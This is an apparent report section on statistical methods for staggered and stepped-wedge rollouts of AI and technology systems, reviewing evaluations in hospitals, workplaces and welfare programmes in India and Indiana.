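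Effects can also vary with calendar time. A drafting system might do badly in the months after a change in the law, whether an office has used it for a week or a year. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, warn that an analysis by exposure time can give an answer with the wrong sign if the effect depends on calendar time, and that analysing by calendar time is just as dangerous if the effect depends on exposure time.

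The agency could make either mistake. If the harm builds up with use, as in the table of weights, but the agency estimates an effect for each calendar period, the average estimate is a fall of 0.13 points, no better than the standard regression's. Suppose instead that, in every office that has it, the system removes 2 points in period 2, does nothing in period 3 and adds 1 point in period 4. The average over those periods is a fall of 0.33 points, but the exposure-time model would show a rise of 0.17, because it gives three times as much weight to period 4 as to period 2. The standard regression comes close, with a fall of 0.3, and Lee and colleagues also find it fairly robust when effects follow the calendar.

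So the exposure-time model is not a safe default. The proof by Wang and colleagues holds only if the analysis correctly specifies how the effect varies over time. They also describe a model that lets the effect vary with both exposure time and calendar time, but the agency would then have to estimate six separate effects from 12 offices, and could not estimate any for period 5. With so little data, it should decide and explain beforehand whether the effect is more likely to vary with exposure time or calendar time, and also publish the result under the other assumption.

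### What a lottery guarantees

Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show how much freedom a random order gives the analyst. Take wave 1 and the nine waiting offices in period 2:

estimate = (difference in period 2) − β × (difference in period 1)

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, and a plain comparison of the two groups sets it to 0. When a lottery assigns the start dates, any value of β gives the right answer on average, because the difference between the groups in period 1 is due to chance. The analyst can therefore choose the β that gives the most precise estimate. For the agency this is about 0.5, since roughly half of the variation between offices in period 1 carries over into period 2. The standard error is then 0.80 points, compared with 0.92 for difference-in-differences and 0.93 for the plain comparison.

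The gain in precision was much larger in Chicago, where police officers received training, in random order, on treating the public fairly. The original study reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, and influenced debates about policing. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error in the study and corrected it with the original team. The corrected analysis, using the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, found no significant effect on complaints but could not exclude a fall of up to 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna could exclude any fall of more than 13% by making full use of the random order. The evidence on the use of force remained borderline.

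### What an analyst must assume without a lottery

If managers chose the order, the analysis must assume parallel trends, meaning that outcomes in early and late offices would have changed by the same amount without the system. If the agency begins with offices that have just hired better supervisors, errors there will fall anyway, and the estimate will include that fall as an effect of the system.

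Nobody can test this assumption directly. Researchers can only check whether the groups moved together before the first start date, and the agency cannot do this with only one baseline period. With three, it could compare changes over two periods, but the comparison would have a standard error of 0.92 points. If wave 1 was improving faster than the others by a quarter of a point per period, the check would usually miss it, so passing the check with so little data would be weak evidence for the assumption.

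A failed check for parallel trends is more informative than a passed one. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to American states that raised their minimum wage at different times between 2001 and 2007, and found lower teenage employment afterwards. But when they tested for parallel trends, they found evidence against them, even after allowing for differences between counties, so they told readers to interpret the employment finding with care.

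Whether the assumption holds also depends on the units. Suppose that a simpler form removes a third of all errors everywhere, so the error rate falls from 6% to 4% in one office and from 3% to 2% in another. If only the first office has just received an AI system, and the system is useless, comparing the changes in percentage points makes it appear to reduce errors by one point, while comparing proportional changes correctly shows no effect. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that this sensitivity is typical when the timing is not random.

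Even after a lottery, a second assumption is necessary: no anticipation, meaning that offices do not change their behaviour because they know the system is coming. A manager in wave 2 might leave vacancies open in period 2 because the AI is due in period 3. Errors in that office then rise, which makes wave 1 look better by comparison in period 2. The system also appears to bring an improvement when it reaches wave 2, because errors there were unusually high just before. Waiting offices are owed a start date, but knowing it makes anticipation more likely. The agency can ask managers to keep staffing unchanged until the start, and can measure each office's change from two periods before its start instead of one. He et al. had a similar worry about developers who tried Cursor before their project officially adopted it, so they left the month before adoption out of their test of earlier trends.

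### When the system affects offices that are still waiting

All these methods assume that the waiting offices show what happens without AI. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) calls it interference when one unit's outcome depends on what other units receive. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) assumes no interference in a trial of palliative care at 11 hospitals, on the grounds that the hospitals did not interact, but twelve offices of one agency almost certainly do interact.

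The direction of the error depends on which habits spread between offices. If caseworkers in waiting offices learn better habits from colleagues who use the system, their error rate falls too, and the trial understates the benefit. Shared staff can also lead the trial to understate a harm. If the system makes caseworkers careless and raises their error rate by one percentage point, but staff who cover shifts in waiting offices raise the rate there by 0.4 points, the trial will show a harm of only 0.6 points.

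Displaced demand can make a system appear to reduce errors when it does not. Suppose the system has no effect on errors, but each wave 1 office sends 20 difficult claims to the waiting offices in period 2 because the system cannot handle them. If a fifth of decisions on such claims contain a serious error, each wave 1 office now makes 12 errors in 380 claims, or 3.2%. The nine waiting offices share the 60 extra claims, and their error rate rises to 4.3%. The system seems to lower the error rate by more than a percentage point, although the agency makes as many errors as before. The agency can avoid this by counting every claim under the office where the claimant applied, whichever office decides it, which gives both groups an error rate of 4%.

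Spillover also tends to grow during a rollout. In period 2, three offices with AI could influence the nine still waiting, and by period 4 there are nine that could influence the remaining three. A steady effect may seem to shrink over calendar time because the comparison group becomes more like the offices with AI.

An agency can limit spillover when it designs the rollout. It can start offices that share staff at the same time and treat them as one cluster, though if its 12 offices work in pairs, this leaves only six units to draw lots for. It can also ban transfers of staff and claims between early and waiting offices, if the ban doesn't harm claimants. A larger agency could measure spillover with a two-stage lottery. It first draws lots to decide which districts will have many early offices and which will have few, then draws the early offices within each district. The difference in results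 between waiting offices in the two kinds of district is an estimate of the spillover. This works only if there is little spillover between districts, and it requires far more than 12 offices.

### Drawing conclusions from very few offices

Claims from one office share a manager, a building and a local labour market, so treating the trial's 24,000 claims as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in the estimated effect. The standard methods that account for this clustering may also be unreliable with only 12 offices, as Hussey and Hughes warned.

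A permutation test avoids this by using the lottery itself. *Novel Methods for the Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Calculate the effect from the real order of starts.
2. Shuffle the order at random, leave the results of each office as they are, and calculate the effect again.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffled orders that give an effect at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

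If the system has no effect, the result under the real order should not stand out from the results under the other possible orders. There are 369,600 ways to divide 12 offices into four waves of three, which is plenty for this comparison. With four offices, one per wave, there are 24, so the smallest possible p-value is about 4%. With two offices there are only two orders, so the p-value cannot be below 50%.

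The shuffling has to follow the rules of the real lottery. If the agency had put its six high-need offices in the first two waves and the other six in the last two, it could shuffle only within each half, which leaves 400 possible orders. If there was no lottery, the test needs a reason to treat the order as random. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) allows shuffling when the order is "as-if" random, but an order that managers chose by readiness would not qualify.

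A permutation test keeps false alarms at the stated rate, but it can't make a small trial more sensitive. Repeating the analysis with one office left out each time is also useful. Li and colleagues use the spread of such results to calculate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. The results also show whether the finding depends on a single office, which is a real risk for long exposures because those estimates depend entirely on the three offices in wave 1.

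### A checklist for published analyses

1. Find out how the organisers chose the order. If they did not draw lots, look for several periods of data from before the first start, and for a reason to expect parallel trends.
2. Check that the analysis compares places within the same period. A before-and-after figure, or a pooled comparison of AI and non-AI results, includes the background trend.
3. Look for effects by exposure time. If there is only one overall figure from a standard regression, *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* suggests repeating it without the last periods, or with a fixed number of periods after each start. A large change in the result is a warning.
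4. Count the places still waiting at the longest exposure time. If there are none, the study has no direct evidence about effects that take that long.
5. See whether the researchers chose between exposure time and calendar time before they had the results, and whether the other choice changes the sign.
6. Ask when the waiting places learned their start dates, and whether their results shifted shortly before they started.
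7. Consider whether staff, cases or know-how could have moved between places, and which way that would push the result.
8. Count the clusters, not the cases. With fewer than about 20 or 30, look for a permutation test or another method made for small numbers, and for a check that no single place drives the result.

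## What staged evaluations of AI in hospitals and workplaces have found

Few organisations have chosen at random who gets an AI system first. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, searched eight databases for research related to nursing and midwifery. They found ten evaluations designed to support causal claims about a machine-learning system, and only two were stepped-wedge trials. Researchers have run a few more in other parts of medicine. Most measured how staff behaved, which changes faster than patients' health.

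### Early trials of alerts and reminders

Cancer doctors often put off asking very ill patients what care they want near the end of life. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to predict which patients were likely to die within six months. Clinicians got a weekly email comparing their record of having these conversations with their colleagues', and a text message before they saw a high-risk patient. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Groups of clinicians started in random order. The share of appointments with a documented conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. But the trial tested the predictions, emails and texts together, so a simpler way of choosing patients might have worked as well.

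Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) introduced stroke software at four Houston-area hospitals in random order (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*). The software checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team by phone. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). Starting sooner probably helps, because brain tissue dies while the artery is blocked, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

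Alerts do not always speed up treatment. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues that tested software for predicting septic shock, a dangerous complication of infection, in four American emergency departments for children. The software ran silently in departments still waiting for alerts, so the researchers could know which children it would have flagged. Staff gave early treatment in 39.0% of cases with visible alerts and 38.9% of cases without them. The alerts made no material difference to how soon children got antibiotics or how many went into shock.

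### Finding patients who need an interpreter

The Mayo Clinic's stepped-wedge trial bears most directly on fairness. Hospital patients who prefer a language other than English often go without a professional interpreter because interpreters are scarce and clinicians do not always ask for one. *Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care* (Strechen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only 14 to 16% of these patients at the clinic's hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, saw an interpreter in person.

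Each weekday at 7 a.m., an operator used a machine-learning score to rank these patients by how complex their care was. The interpreter service then sent each patient's nurse a message with a number to call, but the nurse still had to arrange the interpreter. The trial covered 35 hospital units, which switched to the new arrangement in random order, seven at a time, between May 2023 and June 2024.

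*Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (Barwise, Strechen and colleagues, 2026) compared 749 admissions without the messages with 672 admissions with them. Kosmidis and colleagues report the main result, that 41% of the first group and 44% of the second saw an interpreter. After adjustment for calendar time and differences between units, the odds of seeing one were 1.40 times as high with the messages (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.00). From a starting rate of 41%, that would be a rise to about 49%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 58%. Patients did not see an interpreter any sooner. Barwise and colleagues think the result justifies a larger trial, which seems fair, but it does not yet show that the messages work.

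The raw gap of three percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 1.13. Admissions with the messages came later on average, so adjustment could raise the ratio to 1.40 if interpreter use was falling for other reasons, but the result would then depend heavily on the statistical model being right. The trial also had only 1,421 admissions, far fewer than planned. Strechen and colleagues had based their power calculation on 12 clusters with 500 to 700 eligible patients each, or at least 6,000 in all.

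The early and waiting units shared the same interpreters, so sending one to a patient in an early unit may have left a patient in a waiting unit without one. That would be unfair and harmful to the second patient, and it would make the messages look more effective than they were. The trial measured who saw an interpreter and how soon, but not whether patients understood their care better or suffered fewer mistakes.

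It also did not reach some patients. The researchers excluded patients who used sign language and those whose records showed neither a language nor any use of an interpreter. Patients whose language no staff interpreter spoke could be on the list but not benefit from it.

### AI note-taking in Wisconsin

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, tested Abridge's software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025), the health system was buying the licences anyway but could not give them to everyone at once. It therefore randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial.

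A pilot with 20 clinicians revealed a serious fault. Staff had removed a list of diagnoses from the standard template to simplify the notes, and the share of diagnoses recorded correctly in the notes and billing codes then fell from 79% to 35%. Reviewers found this by checking 797 visits by hand. The health system's automatic monitor tracked how much clinicians used the software and how long they spent on notes. Its figures also got worse during those weeks, but by amounts that could have been due to chance. Staff restored the list and retrained the clinicians, and accuracy returned to 80%. The AI had not caused the fault, but an agency that changes its forms to suit an AI system could easily make a similar mistake.

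In the trial, clinicians' burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of AI note-taking. Their sense of professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.04, and the researchers required one below 0.025 for each outcome because they had two main outcomes.

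In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), the lottery happened to put the most burnt-out clinicians in the last wave. Average starting scores for the three waves were 2.36, 2.33 and 2.74, so wave 1 was about 0.18 points less burnt out than the other two on average before anyone had the software. In a plain comparison of the waves in the first six weeks, that difference would have looked like an effect of the software. The researchers' model allowed for each clinician's usual level of burnout, which removes much of the problem.

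The saving in after-hours work is less certain than the saving in time spent on notes. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of the researchers' talk, reports 30 minutes less work outside working hours and 21 minutes less time on notes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of the after-hours figures, that saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in time on notes held up in a similar check.

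The clinicians had volunteered, knew when they had the software, and rated their own well-being. Some may have felt worse while waiting because they were looking forward to the software, which would exaggerate the benefit. The trial provides little evidence about patients who speak other languages, since 98% of the consultations were with people who preferred English. Abridge could also change the software without telling the researchers, so clinicians in week 15 may have used a different version from those in week 2.

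*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a parallel trice in which 238 doctors used one of two AI products or worked as usual, and both products reduced the doctors' perceived workload. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, rates the certainty of the evidence as limited. Most of the research covers two products, and a new setting might see no reduction in burnout.

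UW Health expanded the software to more than 550 clinicians after the trial. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The researchers did not measure the well-being of the people who had worked as scribes.

### A parallel trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a three-month parallel trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a language model that read each patient's record as they filled it in and warned of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

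Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, possibly because the lottery spread patients unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, this imbalance makes the raw comparison misleading. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

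The assistant did improve the officers' records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. An earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But better records and fewer errors do not necessarily make patients healthier, because many recover whatever the officer does.

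A panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious kind of warning. The panel considered 92% of the assistant's responses safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A version that officers trusted more might help patients more, but its unsafe or inappropriate responses would also be more dangerous.

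The researchers found no sign that the assistant had harmed anyone. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group, and independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the AI. With so few events, the odds of death or admission could be anywhere from 70% lower with AI to nearly twice as high. The team considered extending the trial but estimated from simulations that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

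In one unfavourable secondary result, officers with AI had about 12% lower odds of identifying patients at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this may be due to chance. The result is still worth checking in the next trial, because a missed warning about diabetes would do most of its harm long after 14 days.

### Two studies of one cardiac-arrest alarm

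DeepCARS, from the Korean company VUNO, uses four routine vital signs to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward will have a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied three Korean hospitals that introduced the system on different dates, in an order that was not randomised. A high score produced an on-screen alert, but staff did not have to act on it.

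The study compared 70,933 admissions before the start dates with 93,828 afterwards. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, ward cardiac arrests were 21% less common with DeepCARS (interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital were 15% less common (10% to 21%).

The hospitals started using DeepCARS at different times, but the main analysis is close to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers left calendar year out of the model because the periods with and without DeepCARS overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024. The result therefore includes any background trend. A national disruption of Korean health care in 2024 also covered almost the whole period after one hospital started using the system.

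Kim and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching patients from the same hospital and calendar year. Deaths were then 29% lower with DeepCARS, which was still statistically significant. Arrests were 27% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 60% lower to 32% higher. The estimated fall in arrests had not shrunk, but there were too few arrests to be sure of it. This check is weaker than it sounds because, within one hospital and one year, it can only compare the months before and after the start date, without using the hospitals that were still waiting.

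The fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a system that predicts cardiac arrests. Before adjustment, there were about 3 fewer arrests and 22 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions, so preventing arrests cannot explain most of the fall in deaths. DeepCARS might also have helped staff treat other kinds of deterioration earlier, but patients did not get intensive treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert. A 15% fall in deaths means about 170 lives saved, and only 1,240 patients in the DeepCARS group triggered an alert. If the alerts caused the whole fall, they saved roughly one in seven of those patients. Staff could also see scores too low to trigger an alert, which may have helped other patients, but a background trend seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the fall.

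Patients who still had an arrest fared worse with DeepCARS. Of these patients, 79% died or left hospital with serious brain damage, compared with 62% of arrest patients without DeepCARS, though the difference was not quite significant. Before adjustment, arrests with a poor outcome were about equally common in both groups, at 9 per 10,000 admissions, so the whole fall was in arrests from which patients recovered well. Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepCARS prevented the more reversible cases and left the most severe ones. If so, it mostly prevented arrests that patients would have survived in fairly good health, which is worthwhile but less impressive than the headline figure.

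A randomised trial of the same product, DeepCARS, should provide better evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial in four large Korean hospitals. An independent statistician randomised the order in which the hospitals started using the system, and the trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The researchers expect results in 2027. They will look mainly at patients who trigger an alert, so DeepCARS also ran in the waiting hospitals, with its alerts hidden from staff, to identify the same kind of patient there.

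The trial may still not settle the question. Its planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in arrests, from 6.7% of these patients to 4%. If the true fall is 21%, as in the three-hospital study, the trial has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Four hospitals is also very few clusters, though the researchers plan to correct for this statistically.

The safety rules are loose. The protocol sets no criteria for withdrawing DeepCARS, on the grounds that the risk is minimal. An independent board checks the results three times during the rollout. If cardiac arrests are more than 50% above the level for the same months in earlier years, the board must review them and can consider changing or ending the trial. Because this check compares arrests with past years instead of with the hospitals still waiting, a background fall in arrests could hide harm. If arrests would have fallen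 by 20% anyway, DeepCARS would have to raise them by almost 90% from that lower level to trigger a review. Doctors at the hospitals can also report a suspicious case to the board at any time, but only if they recognise it as suspicious.

VUNO employs four of the three-hospital study's nine authors and the VITAL-MD protocol's first author, and it stores the trial's data on its servers. The protocol includes sensible protections: an outside firm analyses the results, VUNO's staff cannot see outcomes before the data are final, and funders cannot block publication. A trial by people with no connection to the company would still be more convincing.

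### When a control group weakens a good result

In a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, another system that warns of deterioration, Kosmidis and colleagues report that the risk of death on general medical wards was 26% lower after its introduction than before, excluding patients in palliative care. Compared with the change over the same period on control wards, which did not have the alerts, the risk was 21% lower, with an interval from 50% lower to 24% higher. The two estimates are similar, so CHARTwatch may well save lives, but the wide interval makes the evidence much weaker than the first figure suggests.

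Researchers compared 94 American nursing homes that had added AI to their records system with 124 that had the same system without it. The homes with AI improved more on 16 of 18 measures of quality. The two groups passed the researchers' test for parallel trends before the AI arrived on only 11 of those 16, so the larger improvements on the other five may just continue a difference that already existed.

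A comparison can also mislead if the system affects the control group. In one American study, AI picked out urgent messages from patients and moved them up the nurses' queue, which had previously run in order of arrival. The researchers compared the change in waiting time for urgent messages with the change for less urgent ones, and estimated a saving of 9 minutes during office hours. But moving one message forward pushes others back. The comparison would also give 9 minutes if nurses read urgent messages 6 minutes sooner and the rest 3 minutes later. That may be worthwhile, since urgent messages matter more, but the method counts any added wait for other patients as time saved on urgent messages.

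### Who gained in a customer-support centre

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by online chat. The agents' company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The researchers compared agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it, using one of the newer methods for staggered rollouts. The company did not assign access by lottery in the main rollout, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups' outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the assistant.

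With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled resolved about 30% more. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it probably passed on the habits of the best agents to the others. The best agents had little to learn from it, and its suggestions may have distracted them.

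These results point to a drawback of giving a new tool to the most trusted staff first. A company that began with its best agents would have made the people with most to gain wait longest. It would also have seen a small gain in speed and a small loss of quality, and might have abandoned a tool that greatly helped everyone else.

### How many studies looked for harm

The table lists the eight completed studies with staggered starts or random assignment that this section describes in most detail. It omits VITAL-MD because that study has no results yet.

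| Study | How people or places got the system | Size | Main outcome | Could it reveal harm to patients or customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues | Staged, random order | 78 clinicians | Conversations about care | No |
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Staged, random order | 4 hospitals | Time to treatment | Only delays |
| Scott and colleagues | Staged, random order | 4 emergency departments | Early treatment | Only missed or late treatment |
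| Barwise and colleagues | Staged, random order | 35 hospital units | Use of interpreters | Only lower use |
| Afshar and Baumann | Staged, random order | 66 clinicians | Clinicians' well-being | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Parallel, random | 103 clinical officers | Treatment failure | Yes, if the harm was large |
| Kim and colleagues (three hospitals) | Staged, not random | 3 hospitals | Cardiac arrests on wards | Yes, but mixed with any background trend |
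| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Staged, not random | 5,172 agents | Problems resolved per hour | No |

None of the eight studies was designed mainly to detect harm, either overall or to a subgroup, and only two had a main outcome that measured patients' health directly. The Mayo Clinic trial focused on a disadvantaged group, but it tested whether those patients got more help. Agweyu and colleagues looked for differences by age and sex and found none, but their trial included only 491 babies under one year old. At the average failure rate, about ten of them would have had treatment failures, far too few to show whether the assistant was worse for babies.

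A trial planned in Brazil may cover a wider range of people. Its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, describes a stepped-wedge trial of AI that reads chest X-rays. The clusters are whole cities, and public, private and charitable clinics will all take part so that the trial includes rich and poor areas. The trial can show whether AI helps poorer patients only if the researchers report those patients' results separately.

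Testing for harm does not always require a larger trial. The Kenyan result was consistent with at most about one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients. If the researchers had set a limit beforehand of two extra failures per 1,000, the same data would have met it, and they could have concluded that the assistant did not make treatment failure appreciably more common.

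## What phased technology rollouts in public services have shown

Governments have introduced technology in stages on a much larger scale than hospitals have, often in services that people depend on for food or rent. Officials have usually chosen the order, and researchers have later treated the staggered dates as an experiment. In two Indian states, officials agreed beforehand to set the order by lottery.

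### Two lotteries in India

India guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, but officials stole a good deal of the pay. An official might report that a labourer had earned 150 rupees when she had earned 100, hand her 90 and keep 60. The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with Smartcards. Women hired from each village checked a recipient's fingerprint against the record on the card, then paid the recipient in cash. The state also used this system to pay pensions.

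The project began in 2006 with one bank in charge of each district. By late 2009 the banks in eight of the 23 districts had made very little progress, so the state gave those districts to other banks and agreed to set the order of the rollout across 296 subdistricts by lottery. The lottery put 112 subdistricts first, 139 in the middle and 45 last (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016, *Building State Capacity*). The researchers surveyed only the first and last groups. Staff could enrol people in the middle group during the surveys, so the state did not have to stop work to preserve the comparison. The last group started more than two years after the first.

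After two years the early areas made only about half of their payments through the new system, but workers there were already getting their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spending 22 minutes less collecting each payment. Household earnings from the work scheme rose by 24% with no increase in government spending, because officials were stealing less. The share of wages that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31%.

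The main fear had been that people whose fingerprints would not scan, or who never got a card, would lose their pay. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign of this. They ranked the households in each group by how well they did, and at every rank, households in the early areas did at least as well as those in the waiting areas. This is reassuring about poor households as a group, but individual households could still have lost. Suppose the old system pays one household 100 rupees a week and another 200, and the new system pays the first 200 and the second 150. The lower payment has risen from 100 to 150 and the higher is still 200, so a comparison by rank shows no loss, although the second household is 50 rupees a week worse off.

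Households without a card did worse in one respect. In villages that had switched, they were 12 percentage points less likely to have worked on the scheme than households in the waiting areas, while those with a card were 25 points more likely. But people who weren't working had less reason to get a card, so the cards may have caused little of the difference.

Muralidharan and colleagues suspect that the cards did little harm because the state never made them compulsory. A village switched to the cards once 40% of its recipients had enrolled, and the new staff paid everyone else in cash using a paper list. This left a loophole for fraud, but nobody lost a week's wages because a scan failed.

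The people who waited for the cards missed a benefit. The researchers estimate that the cards would prevent the theft of $38.5 million a year in wages across the eight districts. If the 45 waiting subdistricts were of average size, officials there kept roughly $4 million a year that labourers would have received with the cards.

In 2013 the state nearly scrapped the cards because local officials who were losing illicit income kept passing on stories of problems. It decided to keep them partly because of the trial's results and partly because about nine in ten recipients who had used the new system preferred it.

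The same three economists then studied fingerprint checks on subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand, where a lottery again set the order of the rollout, and the results were much worse. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell during the reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost access to their benefits at some point.

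Only one of the reforms' two parts, the fingerprint check at the ration shop, was randomised. On its own, the check did not reduce theft, and households that had not yet linked an identity number to their ration card received about a tenth less food because of it. If such households are a fifth of the total, the average ration falls by only 2%, which researchers could mistake for chance in a survey.

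Later the state used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced its deliveries by that amount. Many dealers no longer had that grain, so their customers received less than they were due. Most of the fall in corruption and much of the exclusion came with this second step. The evidence on this step's effects is weaker because the lottery did not cover it.

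Researchers disagree about how to judge the whole package. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder, Drèze and colleagues object that the three economists' summary of their own findings is misleading. They call the fingerprint checks "pain without gain", and they do not think the deductions, which the state soon abandoned, change that verdict much. The randomised evidence supports their view of the checks themselves. The reforms look better only if one counts the savings from the abandoned deductions.

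Similar technology did little visible harm in one state and a great deal in another, most likely because the states differed in what happened when a person's fingerprint check failed. Everyone in Andhra Pradesh had a fallback, so a trial there could not have revealed how the checks would work without one.

### How Indiana's averages hid who lost benefits

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to take over much of the processing of its welfare claims. Until then, each family had dealt with its own local caseworker. Under the new system people applied online or by phone, and call-centre staff worked through a computerised queue of tasks, so a claimant spoke to somebody different every time.

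In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) reconstruct the rollout from court documents and administrative records. State officials set the order and left the most populous counties until later because they expected a harder transition there. The system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, with 33 of its 92 counties still without the system.

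The call centres were overwhelmed almost at once. Staff treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, and the refusal letters did not explain what was wrong. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One woman lost her health cover and food benefits because she missed a phone interview while in hospital with terminal cancer. Some call-centre workers recommended refusals early to make their processing times look better, which is a good reason not to judge such a system by its speed.

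Wu and Meyer compared the automated counties with those still waiting, excluding the two largest counties. One year after automation, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for food benefits (SNAP), 24% lower for cash aid to families (TANF) and 4% lower for health cover (Medicaid).

The counties' own figures understated the damage. Six months after the start, the share of people on food benefits had fallen by 10% in the first wave but by 3% or less in the second and third. The later waves coincided with the recession, which was increasing claims everywhere. A manager watching only the counties in those waves would have seen little change and might have concluded that the early problems were over.

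A second average was even more misleading because it hid the departure of needier people. Those who remained on food benefits in the automated counties had slightly lower incomes, less education and more disability than before, relative to the other counties. An official could have concluded that help was going to the people who needed it most. Wu and Meyer looked separately at people joining and leaving the programme. They found that fewer people joined, and that it was mainly better-off applicants who dropped out of the process. But more people left, and the extra leavers were needier than usual. Their earlier incomes were about 8% lower than those of leavers elsewhere, and they were more likely to be disabled.

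Recipients had to renew their claims regularly, and each renewal was another chance to lose a document or miss a call. Families on cash aid renewed every six months and people on Medicaid usually once a year, which seems to explain most of the difference in enrolment between the programmes. Even among people who had been receiving all three benefits, enrolment in cash aid fell by 11.5% over three years, while enrolment in Medicaid hardly changed.

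Indiana's system may have done some of what the state wanted. The share of food-benefit cases that were overpaid fell sharply after 2008, so some of the people the system kept out were probably not entitled to benefits. But that does little to justify removing disabled people from the rolls at renewal.

To be cautious, the state started away from the big cities, but this sent the untested system to counties that were poorer and relied more on welfare. The counties in the first wave relied on welfare most, and they were also affected most, partly because they had the system longest. Counties with high poverty rates lost a larger share of their enrolment than others, by about 8 percentage points for food benefits.

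The benefits agency with 12 offices could miss the same kind of harm, because its main measure is serious errors as a share of decisions. Suppose an AI system asks claimants for extra documents, and 20 of an office's 400 claimants give up. Without the system, the office would have made 16 serious errors, including two on those 20 cases, which were difficult. It now makes 14 errors in 380 decisions, so its error rate falls from 4% to 3.7%. If 15 of the people who gave up were entitled to benefits, the system has deprived them of money. Counting those 15 cases as errors and including everyone who applied would put the rate at 29 in 400, or more than 7%.

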